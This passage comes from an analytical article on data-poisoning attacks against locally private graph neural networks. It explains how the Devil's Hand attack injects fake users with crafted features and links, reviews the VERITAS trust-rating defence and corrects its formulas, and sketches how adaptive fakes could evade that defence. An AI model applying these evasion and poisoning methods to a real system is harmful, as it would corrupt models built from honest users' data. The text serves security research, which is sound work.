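| 0.01 | 50.2% | 100.5 | −99.5 | 50% |

The last column shows why it is hard to check users' reports. Two users both know whether they are friends, so without noise, a disagreement between their reports would show that one of them lied, as Imola and colleagues point out. But the noise added for privacy often makes honest friends' reports disagree too.

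### From noisy reports to a trained model

LPGNN, which Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez introduced in 2021, applies this idea to GNNs. Varun, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, describe its main steps:

1. Each device picks some of the user's features at random and sends a noisy version of them.
2. The server corrects the reports so that they are right on average.
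3. The server averages each user's features with those of users up to a chosen number of links away, which cancels much of the noise.
4. Each device also sends a noisy label, and the server trains a GNN on the averaged features while correcting for label errors.

The third step relies on homophily and on honest users' errors pointing in different directions. Fake users can skew all their reports in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel the errors.

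Because users report their own labels in LPGNN, an attacker can choose the fakes' labels too.

### How Devil's Hand places its fake users

*Devil's Hand* introduced the first poisoning attack on this kind of private graph learning. The attacker registers fake users, gets them linked to real ones and sends crafted reports to the server. The protocols it attacks add noise only to features, so the server can see the links.

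The attacker makes three choices:

- **Features.** Fake users don't have to add noise, so they can send any values the protocol accepts. Sending the same values from every fake does the most damage. If ten fakes each push a feature by one unit in the same direction, the total is ten units. If each picks a direction at random, the total is typically about three.
- **Links to real users.** The attacker divides the target users among the fakes, with only one malicious link per target.
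- **Links between fakes.** These stop honest neighbours from diluting a fake's values when the server averages over several links.

For example, suppose a target has four honest neighbours and one fake neighbour. Honest users have the value 0 and the fake has 10. In each round, every user's value is replaced by the plain average of their own value and their neighbours' values. If the fake's only neighbour is the target, the fake's value drops to 5 after one round, and the target's value is 1.1 after two. If the fake is also linked to three other fakes with the value 10, its value only drops to 8 after one round, and the target's value is 1.6 after two.

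The default budget is large by the standards of this field. The attack targets 9% of users and adds 0.8 fakes per target, an injection rate of 7.2%. On a graph the size of Cora, that would be about 244 targets and 195 fakes. The limit on links is stricter, as the fakes would have only about 244 links to real users, an average of 1.25 each, whereas ten of AFGSM's fakes can all link to one target.

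Identical reports could also expose the fakes. With a very small $\epsilon$, each device may report only one randomly chosen feature, so on a graph like Cora each feature would get about two honest reports. If 27 fakes all reported the same feature, a simple count would reveal them. The attacker could spread the reports over many features, but would lose some of the advantage of pushing in one direction. *Devil's Hand* considers several defences and finds their effect limited.

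### Does more privacy mean more damage?

Stronger privacy gives each fake report more influence, but it also makes the model less accurate when there is no attack. For example, suppose 1,000 honest users, 300 of whom have an illness, are joined by ten fake users who always send "yes".

| $\epsilon$ | Average estimate without fakes | Average estimate with fakes | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
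| 1.1 | 30% | 31.2% | 2.7 points |
| 0.1 | 30% | 40.1% | 31 points |

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the fakes shift the estimate by ten points, but random error is three times as large. With 100,000 users and 1,000 fakes, the shift would still be ten points, but random error would fall to about three points. So the attack matters most when the server combines reports from many people, which is also when private learning works best.

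The same two effects apply to a GNN. Its accuracy under attack will usually be lowest at a small $\epsilon$, but the fakes may not cause most of the loss. *Devil's Hand* uses $\epsilon = 0.01$ by default, where a single yes-or-no answer is almost a coin toss. To isolate the damage from the fakes, a researcher has to compare poisoned and clean models at the same $\epsilon$.

Fake users can also distort statistics computed from privately reported graphs. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2026) use them to distort the server's estimates of the targets' degrees, triangles, clustering and path lengths as a network changes. They don't train a GNN, so they measure changes in these statistics rather than lost accuracy. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Graphs*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025)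 study attacks on such statistics in graphs that don't change.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the attacks generally distorted degrees less as $\epsilon$ rose from 1 to 4. But each fake user's links were capped at the average degree that the server estimated from noisy data. At a small $\epsilon$, noise creates many false links and raises this average, so some of the extra damage came from allowing fake users more links. On one sparse network of email replies, the damage rose again at higher values of $\epsilon$.

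### Asking users to rate one another

*Trust-But-Verify* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called VERITAS. Three of its authors also worked on *Devil's Hand*. VERITAS adds noise to the links as well as the features, and asks each user to submit a rating for every other user. A rating of 0 means there is no link, and ratings from 1 to 5 indicate increasing trust in a neighbour.

Each device adds noise to the whole list. With $\kappa$ levels of trust, it sends the true rating with probability

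$$p = \frac{e^{\epsilon_a}}{e^{\epsilon_a} + \kappa}$$

and each wrong one with probability $q = 1/(e^{\epsilon_a} + \kappa)$. Here $\epsilon_a$ is the budget for links. At the default settings of $\epsilon_a = 5$ and $\kappa = 5$, a rating is true 96.7% of the time.

The server then looks for users who rate others more highly than others rate them. For user $v$, the suspicion score is the average, over everyone who seems to be linked to $v$, of

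$$(\text{rating that } v \text{ gives}) - (\text{rating that } v \text{ receives}).$$

The formula in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but its explanation and proof need this one. VERITAS removes every user whose score is above a threshold. Before noise, a single neighbour might contribute the following:

| User | Rating given | Rating received | Contribution to suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
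| Close friend | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fake that claims full trust | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fake that claims little trust | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest newcomer | 5 | 2 | 3 |

He and colleagues prove that fakes get higher scores than honest users on average, but only if every fake gives all its neighbours the top rating and every honest neighbour gives the fake the lowest. The second condition is doubtful because those neighbours accepted the link. The newcomer in the table shows how an honest user could look suspicious.

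The proof also misstates the expected gap between fake and honest users as $(2p - 1)(\kappa - 1)$, which is negative at $\epsilon_a = 1$, one of the settings in the experiments. The factor $2p - 1$ should be $p - q$, which makes the gap 0.9 at $\epsilon_a = 1$ and 3.8 at $\epsilon_a = 5$, so the claim that it is positive still holds.

The noise on ratings of strangers is a bigger problem. At the default settings, a 0 becomes a positive rating 3.3% of the time. A user in a graph the size of Cora has about four real neighbours and 2,700 strangers, so they would report about 88 false neighbours. False reports in both directions would add about 173 strangers to the user's suspicion score. This would reduce the expected score of a fake with four links from 3.8 to about 0.09. Honest users' scores would typically vary by 0.25 around zero, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

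These figures follow from the published description, and the experiments may have compared fewer pairs of users. He et al. state that the computation grows with the number of users and links, not the number of possible pairs. But if a server receives only noisy lists, it has no record of which links are real.

### How much accuracy does VERITAS recover?

He and colleagues tested VERITAS on Cora, Citeseer and the social networks LastFM and Twitch. They used 50% of the nodes for training and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives percentage accuracy with 1% fake users, a feature budget of 0.1 and a link budget of 5.

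| Model | Defence | Cora | Citeseer | LastFM | Twitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | None | 69.2 | 67.6 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| GraphSAGE | VERITAS | 75.7 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| Graph attention network | None | 67.4 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Graph attention network | VERITAS | 71.8 | 70.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 |

VERITAS raises accuracy under attack by 3.9 to 6.5 points. However, the paper doesn't report accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the defence recovers. It is also unclear how much VERITAS would harm a system with no fake users. VERITAS keeps any link that both users report. On a graph the size of Cora, noise alone would create about three such links per user, nearly as many as the four real ones.

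Some of the gain probably comes from noise reduction. VERITAS includes two noise-reduction steps from *Going Deeper into Locally Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which should help even when every user is honest. When He and colleagues switched off parts of the defence, accuracy depended most on removing suspicious users, but it also fell without the noise reduction. A fairer baseline would use the same noise reduction and leave out only the removal of users.

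Accuracy fell gradually as the injection rate rose from 0.1% to 4%, a decline the paper describes as moderate.

### An attacker who has read the protocol

He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the public protocol and its privacy budgets, but they don't test fakes designed to evade VERITAS. Each fake could, for example, give its neighbours the lowest rating. If honest neighbours do the same, as the proof assumes, the fake's expected suspicion score is zero.

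This change would barely weaken the attack. VERITAS calculates a confidence score for each link from the two ratings, but keeps every link with a score above zero. The score is zero only when one of the users reports no link, so VERITAS keeps a link with two ratings of 1, and the fake user's features still reach the target.

A fake user might also avoid detection by not adding noise to its report. About 88 strangers would rate the fake by accident, with an average rating of 3, while the fake would report no link to any of them. Its suspicion score would be around −2.7, even if it gave its real neighbours the top rating. VERITAS removes only users with high scores, so it would keep this fake, which would look more trustworthy than almost any honest user. A server could also flag very low scores, but the attacker could then add the normal noise.

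Similarity filters are unlikely to stop fake users, because heavy noise makes honest neighbours' reports look unrelated. Checks on account age and identity should still help.

### How realistic is this attacker?

GANI and AFGSM need a full copy of the graph and its features. He et al. instead assume that an attacker on a private protocol has no access to real users' features, labels or exact neighbours, or to the server's model. The attacker needs only the protocol, a set of targets and a way to get links to them.

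The assumption that an attacker controls the fake users' features is also easier to justify here, because each user's device produces that user's features. Someone who modifies the app can send any valid report. An operator could make this harder by checking that the app is genuine.

Varun and colleagues study a simpler attack on LPGNN. The attacker finds the $n$ users with the most links and connects a fake user with random features and labels to each one. The attacker needs no private data but must know who has the most links. Public follower counts might reveal this on some networks, but it would be difficult to learn on a network that hides friend lists. Popular users spread a fake user's values to more people but are harder to influence.

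The assumption that fake users can get their links is still the hardest to justify. The attack needs only one link per target, but on a network of a million users, a 7.2% budget means creating 72,000 fake accounts and getting 90,000 targets to accept a request.

The victim is also more hypothetical than in other settings. None of these papers identifies a company that trains a GNN on data collected under local differential privacy, though Google, Apple and Microsoft have collected user data that way. The experiments simulate private users by adding noise to public datasets.
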